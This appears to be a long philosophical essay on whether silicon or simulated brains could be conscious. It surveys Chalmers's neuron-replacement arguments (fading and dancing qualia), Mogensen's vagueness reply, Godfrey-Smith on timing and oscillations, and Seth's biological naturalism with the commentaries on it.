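People can be wrong about whether they see. Those with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they aren't. Chalmers says that such people have damaged reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen, Block replied in 2023 that Joe isn't healthy in the relevant way, because the processes he uses to introspect his experience are completely misfiring. If Chalmers answers that these processes are fine because their organisation hasn't changed, he assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Block seems to be right. Joe's introspection is healthy only in the sense that it forms the usual judgments, since it is very bad at forming true ones. Still, Mogensen, who rejects the argument,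 agrees that Joe's case is bizarre and suspects that someone will repair the argument's weakness.

### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, silicon duplicates are conscious, but they might not experience what we do. Your duplicate might see blue where you see red. The intermediate cases would then do nothing to embarrass anyone, since a person who saw purple would still be having vivid experiences and could still tell colours apart. Chalmers needs another argument to rule this out:

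1. Suppose that your silicon duplicate, with the same functional organisation, sees blue where you see red.
2. Imagine replacing 10% of your brain with silicon, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must change the colour noticeably.
3. For simplicity, let that be the step from no silicon to 10%. Surgeons could install the 10% as a backup circuit beside the matching neurons, with a switch to determine which of the two controls the rest of your brain.
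4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make your experience of an apple dance between red and another colour.
5. Your functional organisation would be the same whichever circuit was in control, so you wouldn't notice any change, even while you were staring at the apple.
6. It is extremely unlikely that you could miss such a change. So your duplicate probably sees the same red as you do.

The figure of 10% is a compromise. If the switch replaced half the brain, someone could say that it created a new person each time, who wouldn't notice any change. If it replaced too little, the difference in colour might be too slight to notice, and Chalmers concedes that his argument can't rule out very small differences between duplicates. The argument also doesn't directly cover a duplicate that runs at a different speed, because the duplicate's circuits wouldn't fit into your brain. A computer might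 well run a brain model much more slowly than real time. Chalmers says that the experiment could use a speeded-up version, and that it would be strange if a change of speed altered colours when nothing else could.

In 1995 Chalmers thought that dancing qualia were far harder to accept than fading qualia. Mogensen reports that he has since changed his mind and now thinks the fading argument is stronger. Schwitzgebel (2010) gives one reason to prefer it in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He thinks introspection could easily miss a change in experience if the front of the brain kept receiving the same signals from the back. To notice that an apple had changed colour, you would have to compare it with your memory of a moment ago. The circuits that store and compare colours would be working as if nothing had happened, so it is not obvious why you would notice.

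Chalmers replies that the molecules in your neurons change all the time, and there is no selection pressure to keep them constant as long as the neurons do their job. If experience could change while functional organisation stayed the same, the colours you experience might be changing right now without your noticing. He thinks the only principled way to avoid this conclusion is to say that functional organisation determines experience.

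In his 1978 paper, Block imagines another way to replace the parts. A region of the universe contains intelligent creatures smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so as to imitate ordinary matter. You settle there, and after a few years of eating and breathing, your body consists mostly of these spaceships. Block thinks you would still feel pain, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals, would be unaffected.

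So Block accepts replacement too, but he wants it to preserve electrochemistry as well as signalling. He can say that the ordinary turnover of molecules doesn't change your experience, while a silicon chip might. This requirement doesn't seem arbitrary, but Block hasn't shown that it is the right one.

### Why trust introspection in such strange conditions?

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on rational, attentive people being roughly right about their own experience. He regards this as an empirical fact, and it is hard to deny in ordinary life. But the evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains, whose functional organisation changes along with their experience. As you fall asleep, for example, sounds become fainter, but you also get worse at telling them apart and would no longer say you were wide awake. We have never knowingly observed experience fading while functional organisation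 stayed the same, so we have no evidence of how accurate introspection would be in that case.

Someone who thinks that neurons are necessary for experience also has a specific reason to expect Joe to misjudge his own experience. On their view, his experience depends on tissue that surgeons are removing, while his judgments about it depend on an organisation that they are preserving. It would therefore be surprising if his judgments stayed accurate as the neurons were replaced.

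Chalmers can still say that it is simpler to suppose that consciousness and judgment go together everywhere, which is some reason to accept organisational invariance. But it will be a much weaker reason for people who already have independent grounds for tying experience to living tissue, and they are the people he needs to persuade.

### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Mogensen tries to show that someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can deny that experience would either vanish suddenly or fade, while still assuming that conscious people are right about their experience. His reply depends on the idea that some questions have no definite answer. For example, if we slowly pull hairs from a man's head, there may be a stage at which he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

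Suppose some version of the identity theory is true, and an experience just is a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity. Dave, the person at the start of the replacements, has the pattern that is the experience of watching the basketball game. The pattern stays the same as chips replace his neurons, but it gradually becomes less clear whether it still counts as *brain* activity, because there is no exact proportion of neurons that something needs to be a brain.

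Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, Joe starts with Dave's vivid experience of the game. Later there is no definite answer to whether he has that experience or none, and eventually he definitely has none. At no stage does he have a pale, muffled experience instead.

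If this is right, nobody in the series is definitely conscious and also wrong about what their experience is like. Joe will still claim to be fully conscious when he is only borderline conscious, but Mogensen doesn't find this as strange as Chalmers's original Joe, for two reasons. Anyone who rejects organisational invariance already accepts that the all-silicon duplicate would claim to be conscious when it wasn't. And we have no uncontroversial examples of borderline consciousness, so we can't claim to have learned from experience that borderline subjects get such things right.

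Some philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find it intuitive that a creature either has some experience or has none, with no borderline cases. Mogensen points out that single-celled organisms evolved into human beings by very small steps, and that it is hard to believe that experience began in a single generation. He also thinks that simply denying borderline cases comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity has a reason to expect experience to be vague too.

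Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, so there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. They would have to say that Dave's experience vanishes at a particular neuron. Mogensen tries to make this less shocking with another comparison. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence to read. Dave's experience might likewise grow physically weaker while still presenting bright uniforms, until it could no longer present anything.

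The comparison makes a sudden loss easier to understand, but it works only if people are mostly aware of what their experience presents, such as the yellow of a uniform, and not of the experience itself. Mogensen accepts a moderate version of that view. Someone who thinks we can directly feel how strong our experiences are will still find Joe's ignorance puzzling.

### What if surgeons replaced the visual neurons first?

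Now suppose surgeons replace every neuron that handles vision before any others. If each part of the brain produces its own share of experience, and only neurons can do so, then Joe is definitely blind. He can still hear the crowd and feel his headache, and he says he can see the game. He is conscious and rational but badly mistaken, which is the kind of case Mogensen was trying to avoid.

He avoids it by assuming holism about conscious brain activity. On this view, the neurons that handle hearing produce an experience of sound only as part of an overall pattern that draws together information from many regions. So Joe never loses his sight while keeping his hearing. He has the whole experience, including the colours, as long as the overall pattern counts as brain activity, and he has no experience once it stops counting as brain activity.

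When damage to the visual cortex blinds an ordinary person, visual information is lost from the overall pattern, but Joe's chips still supply it.

In his working paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply, and the assumption does have an odd consequence. Suppose surgeons replaced all of Joe's visual neurons, but these were a small enough part of his brain for the whole to count clearly as a brain. On this view, he would see the red uniforms as vividly as ever, although chips would do all his visual processing. The view therefore implies that chips can support visual experience as long as there are enough neurons elsewhere in the brain. Many people who think that experience needs living tissue would expect the tissue that handles vision to matter more.

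There are still good reasons to take holism seriously. It would explain why your experiences at any moment are parts of one overall experience. It also fits global workspace theory, and Chalmers accepts a version of it, with some caveats. Mogensen argues that if Chalmers keeps this view, he can't use the fading qualia argument against biological theories.

The main scientific alternative is also a problem for Chalmers. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks activity within the visual areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If he is right, holism is probably false. But this activity need not reach the systems people use to report and think about their experience, so healthy people might have experiences they can't introspect. Block holds a similar view and gives up the assumption that introspection is reliable in Joe's case.

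Mogensen allows that somebody may find a middle position that rejects holism for reasons that leave introspection intact. Until someone does, the fading argument looks considerably weaker than it did in 1995. Mogensen describes how chips could remove experience without the absurdities that Chalmers predicted, but none of this is evidence that they would.

### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

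The discussion so far has assumed that a chip can take over a neuron's role perfectly. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, denies that this assumption makes sense. Neurons do more than pass discrete signals to one another, and the exact timing of what they do can matter. If a replacement fires a millisecond late, the brain works slightly differently, and the person's hand may end up a millimeter from where it would have been. As more chips go in, the brain's inner workings and the person's behaviour will both change, "First a little, then a lot." Experience might change too. He cites Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) to support the view that such details matter. Mogensen cites both philosophers for the possibility that the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have a brain's functional organisation.

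Chalmers answered objections like this one in 1995. His principle of organisational invariance is the conditional claim that if a system shares a conscious system's organisation, it has the same kind of experience. If no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon system shares our organisation, and the principle remains true. This is logically correct, but it makes the principle useless to anyone who wants to know whether machines could be conscious.

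Chalmers gives a more helpful answer in his later reply to Godfrey-Smith. He says that a simulation only has to behave as a human being might have behaved, not be a perfect copy of anybody. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later, so sensible behaviour can't depend on perfect timing. A chip would need to be accurate only to within the limits of biological noise, and designers could imitate the noise as well if it turned out to be useful.

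The replacement argument therefore requires only that Joe keep behaving like a normal person and not say that his experience is fading. His words needn't match exactly what he would have said with all his neurons. If he behaves this way while his experience is fading, he is still badly mistaken about it.

This seems a good answer to the worry about small timing errors, but it is less convincing if the errors are systematic. A neuron's timing varies randomly, sometimes early and sometimes late, whereas a billion chips that are all slightly late in the same conditions might upset the brain's rhythms in a way that ordinary noise never does. Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Chalmers settles whether engineers could correct for this, and we could find out only by trying to build the parts.

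One disagreement would remain even with better engineering. Godfrey-Smith thinks experiences can differ in ways too small to notice, because an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is not quite the same. He may be right, but differences that small wouldn't matter much to someone asking whether a machine could have a life like ours.

### Would a real replacement settle the question?

Chalmers now suspects that neuron replacement of this kind is possible and may happen in the coming decades, and he says that we will then have empirical evidence on the dispute. In his 1995 paper, he predicted that during the switch experiment he would report a constant shade of red and become more convinced than ever that organisation determines experience. He admitted that this wouldn't be a proof, but thought that it would be hard to dispute seriously.

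A volunteer's report of no change would not show whether experience survives when a chip replaces some of their neurons. If the chip does the neurons' job, the volunteer will give that report whether or not their experience has changed, because the report is part of what the chip preserves. The report therefore has a probability of 1 whether experience survives or fades, so by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. Any growth in the volunteer's confidence in functionalism would also occur in either case.

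In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. This prediction is plausible, but people would come to believe their friends and relatives were conscious even if they were not.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a similar chip test. Surgeons would use a chip to replace a part of a volunteer's brain that supports conscious experience, such as an area responsible for part of the visual field. The volunteer would then tell them whether any experience was missing. If none was, this would suggest that the chip's material can support consciousness. The test is appealing because it seems to need only honest reports from the volunteer and no theory of consciousness.

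Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". The people who want it are those who worry that silicon might copy the workings of a brain without producing experience. For the same reason, they should worry that silicon might produce a report that all is well without producing experience. The fact that most of the volunteer's brain is still biological doesn't solve the problem, because the biological parts would receive the same signals as before and so wouldn't produce a report of any change.

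If a volunteer did report a gap, the report would also be hard to interpret. The chip might have failed to do what the neurons did, leaving a gap like the one caused by a stroke that destroys part of the visual cortex. Or silicon might work badly only when connected to living neurons, in which case a mind made entirely of chips could still have experiences.

Experiments of this kind would help test Godfrey-Smith's objection. If surgeons could replace large parts of a brain without disturbing how the person talked and acted, it would be hard to maintain that only neurons can play the role of neurons. If every attempt produced confusion or paralysis, his case would be much stronger. But neither result would show directly whether experience depends on the role neurons play or on the neurons themselves.

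### From chips to programs

Suppose the fading and dancing arguments both succeed. Chalmers extends them from chips to people. In his example, tiny people replace the neurons one by one, until they form the neuron-by-neuron version of Block's nation. They then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of what each neuron was doing, until a single person does all the work with pencil and paper. Chalmers says that if the causal organisation survived, the whole system would have experiences, although the person with the pencil wouldn't share them.

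A chip in Joe's head takes the place of a particular neuron and acts directly on the chips and neurons around it. In Block's original nation, however, each citizen carries out one rule of a machine table, the satellites display one state for the whole mind, and no citizen corresponds to any neuron. Replacing neurons one by one would therefore never lead to this nation, so the argument doesn't show that the nation would have experiences.

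An ordinary computer running a brain model stores numbers that represent the neurons, and a processor works through them in batches, reading some and writing others, so it isn't wired like Joe's chips either. Chalmers believes the computer's parts still affect one another in the pattern that matters. Others think the program only describes that pattern. Neuron replacement can't show who is right, because at every stage there is a separate physical part wherever there used to be a neuron.

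## Does consciousness need living tissue?

A chip could take over a neuron's signalling without doing most of what a living cell does. Neurons also burn fuel, repair their membranes, replace worn-out proteins and add to electrical rhythms that spread across the brain. If experience depends on any of these activities, even a perfect copy of the signalling might not produce it.

Biological naturalists believe that experience does depend on something of this sort, though they disagree about what it is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the fullest recent case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* is publishing with replies from other researchers. Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are, so a bacterium might feel nothing. He doesn't insist that life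 be carbon-based. A living thing made from other materials might be conscious, and so might an artificial one if it were really alive.

### Causal powers and "meat machines"

Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for his view that conscious states are higher-level features of what goes on in neurons. He held that the brain produces these states through its causal powers, much as the stomach digests food. On this view, a machine with equivalent powers could be conscious, but it wouldn't acquire them just by running a program.

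Searle left open which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. A neuron can release dopamine, warm the fluid around it and swell in fresh water, and presumably some of these powers have nothing to do with experience. He could fairly reply that people knew the stomach digests food long before anyone understood enzymes. But until someone identifies the relevant powers, engineers can't tell whether a machine they build has them, and nobody can show that a computer lacks them.

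Block has asked whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. The question makes sense because different machinery can perform the same computation. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* gives the example of an AND gate, a component that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. An engineer could build one from an electrical circuit or from water pipes. A brain and a computer might likewise perform the same computations, but experience might depend on the machinery that performs them. This fits with what Block insisted in 1978, that replacement parts in the brain should preserve the electrochemistry of synapses. If only meat machines can be conscious, no program could make a computer conscious, although an artificial brain grown from real cells might be.

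Seth points out that every conscious system we know of is alive, and concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. That seems fair, but the same examples fit the computational view equally well, because every conscious system we know of also has a nervous system that appears to process information.

### Prediction and staying alive

Seth's own, more specific proposal begins with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain maintains a model of whatever is causing its sensory signals. The brain uses the model to predict incoming signals and corrects it using any mismatches, called prediction errors. Seth thinks we experience the model's current best estimate of those causes, not the signals themselves, and he calls perception a "controlled hallucination".

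Some of these signals come from inside the body, and there the model is more useful for regulating it than for finding out about it. When you stand up, for example, your blood pressure has to rise briefly or you would faint. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what this kind of prediction feels like. That would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas the things we see have shapes and positions. He also speculates that a formless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all our other experiences.

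Nothing in this account so far excludes computers, which can also run predictive models. But Seth extends it to how single cells stay alive. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts, and a computer doesn't make its own parts either.

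In neurons, self-maintenance is hard to separate from information processing. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) on neurons that fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A neuron that fires for this reason also sends a signal to its neighbours.

To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid signals that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind, such as a body temperature of 45°C in a human. The improbability of a signal s is its surprisal, −ln p(s), which is zero for a signal that is certain and grows as the signal becomes less likely. An organism has no direct way to measure surprisal, but it can work with a related quantity called free energy:

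F = D − ln p(s)

Here D measures how far the organism's current estimate of the signal's cause is from the best possible estimate. D can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. An organism can reduce its free energy by improving the estimate, which makes D smaller, or by acting to get more probable signals, such as by moving into the shade. Under some common mathematical assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors.

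If cells stay alive by minimising free energy, and brains perceive by doing the same, then metabolism and perception may in some physical sense be the same process. Seth admits that researchers still disagree about what this equivalence means and about the free energy principle's larger claims. But if he is right, conscious perception is continuous with the chemistry of life, and a computer lacks the chemical part of that process. A robot that had to manage its energy and avoid damage would really regulate itself, but Seth says it still wouldn't be autopoietic.

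Seth distinguishes two views: a modest one, that we can understand human consciousness only by considering that we are living things, and a stronger one, that consciousness depends on living material. His account of emotion supports the modest view fairly well. It gives much less support to the stronger one, because feelings could have evolved to keep bodies alive and still be possible in things that aren't alive.

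Another of his arguments concerns computation. Computer engineers keep software separate from hardware, so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. This requires constant error correction, which uses a lot of energy. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, they probably don't do it this way. Their computations may be inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal computation" because it dies with its hardware.

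In a footnote, Seth mentions that in the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on natural selection to configure ordinary reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only with a particular physical layout. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence on temperature by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. The example shows that a function can be very closely tied to its material even in something that isn't alive, which counts against treating such ties as a special feature of living things. The brain's low energy use is also a fact about how brains work, and it gives us no particular reason to think that a more wasteful machine would lack experience.

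### Electrical rhythms

Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends on something more physical. Drawing on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he proposes that two kinds of electrical activity matter to experience. Neurons fire, sending discrete pulses to particular other neurons. Charged atoms also move rhythmically across cell membranes without causing the neurons to fire, and together these movements produce the large, slow oscillations that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The oscillations make neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing changes the oscillations. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may join the activity of a different group of cells.

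Modellers usually concentrate on the pulses, which are easy to treat as signals. The oscillations depend on the physical details of the whole tissue. Seth reports a related proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, who thinks feeling may originate in the electrical potential that even bacteria maintain across their membranes. In animals, Lane attributes this role to mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food. He suggests that the strong fields around mitochondria influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate those fields.

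A non-living machine might well produce such oscillations, with real electric fields that have the right rhythms. But Godfrey-Smith doesn't think a computer could produce them by rapidly writing numbers into memory addresses that stand for points in the brain. The machine would need its own version of these oscillations, with the right physical relations between its parts.

Chalmers replies that a computer running a simulation has real dynamics. Its parts affect one another in patterns of oscillation, so at some level of abstraction it reproduces the brain's dynamics rather than merely representing them. He thinks the dispute is really about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness.

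Suppose that in a simulated brain, the numbers for two regions of cortex rise and fall together. Real voltages in the computer are then changing, and some of these changes cause others in a pattern that matches the brain's. But the computer has no single electric field that spreads through it and acts on every part at once, as the brain does. The two systems therefore share a pattern of change but differ in the forces involved. Some properties survive a change of material as long as the pattern stays the same, as a melody does when a violinist takes over from a pianist, while others, such as how nourishing a meal is, do not. Chalmers thinks experience is more like the melody, mainly because of his arguments from neuron replacement.

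Experiments could settle only part of this dispute. If oscillations affect experience only by changing when neurons fire, a model that reproduces the firing will already include their contribution. If they affect experience directly, a change in the oscillations might alter what someone feels while every neuron fires as before. The person's reports would then stay the same, since speech depends on neurons firing, and researchers could not detect the change in experience.

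*Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith's (2025) published reply to Chalmers, doesn't address the point about real dynamics. Godfrey-Smith says he aimed to show that people's main reasons for believing in substrate independence are bad, and he gives a 10% probability to the view that a simulation could produce roughly humanlike experience. The strength of his criticisms might suggest a more confident rejection.

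In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Seth and 13 co-authors now describe the wider disagreement in much the same terms as Chalmers. They sort theories by the level of description that is critical in each: outward behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. They treat a requirement for a particular substrate as a limit on what can realise the organisation at any of these levels, rather than as a separate level. To show how much the choice matters, they fed different assumptions about current language models into a probability model. The resulting probabilities of consciousness ranged from under 0.01 to about 0.8, though they warn that this range only illustrates the effect of the assumptions and isn't an estimate.

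### Replies to Seth

Leonard Dung, one of the commentators on Seth's article, reduces its argument for biological naturalism to a simple pattern:

1. Only living systems can have some feature F.
2. F is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

The philosopher Bradford Saad uses this pattern in a blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Seth suggests many candidates for F, including autopoiesis, mortal computation and mitochondrial fields, but the argument works only if the same candidate satisfies both premises.

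Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician and consciousness researcher, doubts the first premise. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, he points out that engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to build AI systems. Some experimental chips operate in continuous time and depend on fine-grained timing, as neurons do, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. If self-maintenance was useful enough to evolve, engineers may have reasons to build it too. According to Saad, Schwitzgebel goes further in his commentary, arguing that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. Calling desktops autopoietic stretches the word, because no desktop makes its own chips, but it isn't hard to imagine a robot that makes and fits its own spare parts.

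Kleiner concludes that biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they define life by a property that machines could acquire, they may soon have to say that some machines are alive. If they always choose a property that machines currently lack, they will have to change the definition whenever engineers build machines that have it. Seth can accept the first option, since he already accepts that a living machine might be conscious. He could still deny that an ordinary computer running a brain model has experiences, because the computer wouldn't be maintaining itself, whatever the simulated body was doing.

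Kleiner also proposes a formal way out. In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam defined functionalism about pain by using probabilistic automata, which are machine tables whose rules give the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Kleiner replaces the automaton with any mathematical description at all. His generalised functionalism is true if there is a kind of formal description that satisfies three conditions:

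- Every organism that can feel pain has a description of this kind.
- No such organism divides into parts that each have one too.
- For each description of this kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with that description is in pain exactly when it receives some input from the set.

He then suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description satisfies the conditions. Engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, so on this definition nobody could build a machine whose design made it conscious.

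Kleiner's definition of biological naturalism doesn't require a definition of life, but it seems to move too far from biology. If pain depended on an immaterial soul that no mathematics could describe, biological naturalism would be true by this definition, though biology would have little to do with it. The definition also fits badly with Seth's theory. If organisms turned out to be conscious because they minimise free energy in some particular way, conscious organisms would have a formal description, and biological naturalism would be false by Kleiner's definition.

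Other commentators challenge the second premise. As Saad reports, Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that the body keeps digesting, breathing and fighting infection under general anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask whether any of Seth's features is present only when consciousness is. Predictive processing, for example, seems to occur throughout the brain, including in processes we aren't conscious of.

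These observations show that Seth's features aren't enough for consciousness, which he never claimed they were, but the features could still be necessary. Oxygen isn't enough for a fire either, but we know fires need it because they go out when we remove it. If we stopped a brain's metabolism, the person would lose consciousness, but the neurons would also stop signalling, so we wouldn't know which change was responsible. Michel and the others are right that Seth has no evidence that his features are necessary, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it without first building a brain that signals normally but doesn't metabolise.

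In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth about biology but not about prediction. He accepts that prediction may explain a good deal about perception in complex animals. He objects to the larger idea that everything organisms do serves to reduce surprise. A familiar objection to this idea is that an animal with such a goal should find a dark room and stay there. Godfrey-Smith gives a real example, the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den ambushing passing prey. It has to leave the den and face the uncertainty outside to mate, so a male that stayed in to avoid surprise would have no offspring.

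Seth answered the dark room objection in an earlier book by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. He also mentions corals, which release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once in response to cues in their surroundings. Good timing makes fertilisation more likely, but the coral never receives a signal of whether it succeeded, so a well-timed release can't make its future sensations more predictable.

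This seems to be a good objection to the strongest versions of the free energy principle, and it damages Seth's case because he needs the principle to connect the chemistry of cells with conscious perception. Without that connection, he would have a plausible theory of perception and some interesting facts about cells, but little reason to think that conscious perception requires living cells.

### Which biological claim would rule out conscious machines?

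Many claims that link consciousness to biology have no bearing on whether machines can be conscious. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) points out that when people discovered that consciousness depends on the brain and not the heart, they learned nothing about computers. The same would be true if neuroscientists found a neural state that occurred in people exactly when they were conscious, because some functional state might always accompany it, and a machine might share that functional state.

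An identity theory on which every experience is a biological state would rule out conscious machines, but so would the much weaker claim that every experience requires biology. A dualist could deny that experiences are biological states and still hold that the laws of nature attach experience only to biological states. Others might think that experience depends partly on biology and partly on something outside the body, such as the objects a person is looking at. A functionalist might believe that only the brain's organisation matters, but that the laws of nature prevent anything except a living brain from having that organisation.

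Saad calls what these positions have in common the biological requirement, the claim that in a universe with our laws, anything that has an experience must have some biological state. He doesn't defend the requirement, but suggests that people who argue about biology and machine consciousness should ask whether their evidence bears on it. He also shows that the requirement differs from denying substrate independence. If we are living in a simulation, for example, our consciousness might depend on the silicon in the computer that runs it, in which case the material would matter even though it isn't biological.

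Most of the proposals above need an extra assumption to imply the biological requirement. Searle would need to show that only living tissue has the right causal powers, and Godfrey-Smith would need to show that only living tissue can produce the right oscillations. Seth's view implies the requirement directly, as long as we count a self-producing machine as biological.

However, opponents of S-simulations need only claim that consciousness depends on something that running a program doesn't supply, which is a weaker claim than Saad's requirement. If Godfrey-Smith is right about oscillations, a non-living device with real oscillating fields might be conscious while a computer running a perfect brain model felt nothing. In that case, the biological requirement would be false, and there would still be no simulated subjects. Showing that Seth's features aren't unique to life therefore doesn't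 show that a program could produce experience.

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalism into two "flavors" according to what biology is supposed to make possible. On Flavor One, computers can't achieve some broad ability or kind of behaviour that consciousness requires. On Flavor Two, a computer might match a conscious animal's behaviour and broad abilities but still lack experience because it lacks some fine-grained process. He suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as Flavor One, Searle as Flavor Two, and Block as exploring both. Seth is harder to place, but his view that an accurate enough simulation could have real intelligence without consciousness is closer to Flavor Two.

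A defender of Flavor One would have to show that consciousness requires an ability that computers can't realistically achieve. Schwitzgebel notes that the abilities in leading scientific theories, such as monitoring one's own mental states and integrating large amounts of information, seem like things a computer could do. If frogs are conscious, as he asks us to suppose, the defender would have to say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities. Computers still struggle with fast physical behaviour in a complicated world, but they are improving. Appeals to quantum effects don't help much either, since conscious humans can't factor large numbers quickly as quantum computers can.

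One advantage of Flavor One is that engineers could test it by simulating a brain. It predicts that a simulated person would fail to think or behave like a human being, however carefully the programmers copied the brain. If the simulated person held a normal conversation and learned to play the guitar, that would be strong evidence against Flavor One.

Flavor Two would survive that result. Schwitzgebel objects that this view makes consciousness irrelevant to psychology. He admits that two beings could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well even if only one of them were conscious, but he thinks anyone who believes this needs to argue for it. If one of them is made like us, biological naturalists could again appeal to our own case, but that would only make us more confident that this one is conscious, without giving us a reason to deny that the other is.

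Klatzmann and Doerig make almost the same distinction in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, but ask which kind of biological naturalism scientists could test. They argue that the view is untestable, even in principle, if it says biology matters to consciousness without providing any special ability to process information. Research on consciousness ultimately relies on what people say and do, and a machine that processed information the same way people do would say and do the same things.

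They illustrate this with the electrodes that produce phosphenes in blind people. They say that, on the view they are criticising, the implant might lack the necessary biology, so we could never know whether a patient really saw a light or only reported one. This isn't a good example, because the electrodes only stimulate living neurons in the visual cortex. A biological naturalist therefore has no reason to doubt what the patient says.

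Their general point is sound, but it applies to both sides, as with chip tests, because reports can't show that a silicon brain has experience either. So untestability gives scientists a good reason to work on something else, but little reason to think Flavor Two is false.

Klatzmann and Doerig think that those who believe biology provides special abilities need to show that the relevant feature is unique to living things and that it matters for consciousness. They find that recent proposals tend to show only one of these. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that an artificial device couldn't combine signals in the same way.

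### Octopuses and nitric oxide

The traditional argument on the other side is Putnam's objection to the identity theory from the 1960s. He argued that an octopus can be hungry, as a mammal can, although their nervous systems are very different. If hunger is a single physical state, the two animals must share it, which seems unlikely. Putnam thought it more plausible that they share a functional state that different bodies can realise in different ways. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

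The comparison between octopuses and mammals is a strong argument against identifying hunger with one specific arrangement of mammalian neurons, but it has little bearing on computers. Both kinds of animal have neurons, so the comparison shows at most that living nervous systems can realise the same state in more than one way. Seth stresses that multiple realisability does not imply that any material would do. He prefers to speak of substrate flexibility, the idea that some non-biological materials might support consciousness and others might not.

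The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that the range of suitable materials is probably narrow. As Seth describes her argument, evolution built mental functions gradually on whatever was already in the body, so they came to depend on many details that look arbitrary. Later features relied on earlier ones, which then became very hard to change. Nitric oxide is one of Cao's examples. Most chemical messengers cross a small gap between two neurons, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and spreads in all directions. A silicon replacement would have to detect it at an impractically large number of places.

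Cao's argument makes it much less likely that anyone could replace a brain with chips part by part. It is weaker against a simulation of the whole brain, because the program would represent the nitric oxide too, and simulating its spread would only take more calculation. Seth thinks the number of locations would also be a problem for a simulation. He may be right, but that problem is about computing power. Whether simulated nitric oxide could do what matters for consciousness is another form of the dispute about levels of abstraction.

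Evolution also shaped how our brains work more than it limits what engineers might build. An engineer designing a mind from scratch wouldn't have to reproduce all the accidents of human ancestry, and the resulting mind might be conscious without having experiences like ours.

### Would aliens have to be made like us?

Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel argue for substrate flexibility without relying on anything that resembles a human brain. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, apply the idea that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special place in the universe unless we have evidence for it. In outline, they argue as follows:

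1. Species with complex, sophisticated behaviour have probably evolved many times in the observable universe.
2. These species are probably made of a variety of materials.
3. It would be strange if, out of all of them, only we were conscious, or only we and a small proportion that share our substrate.
4. So consciousness probably doesn't require our particular substrate.

Their argument doesn't require intelligent life to be common. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and they assume only a thousand technological civilisations across all of space and time, or one for every billion galaxies. They cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one per galaxy.

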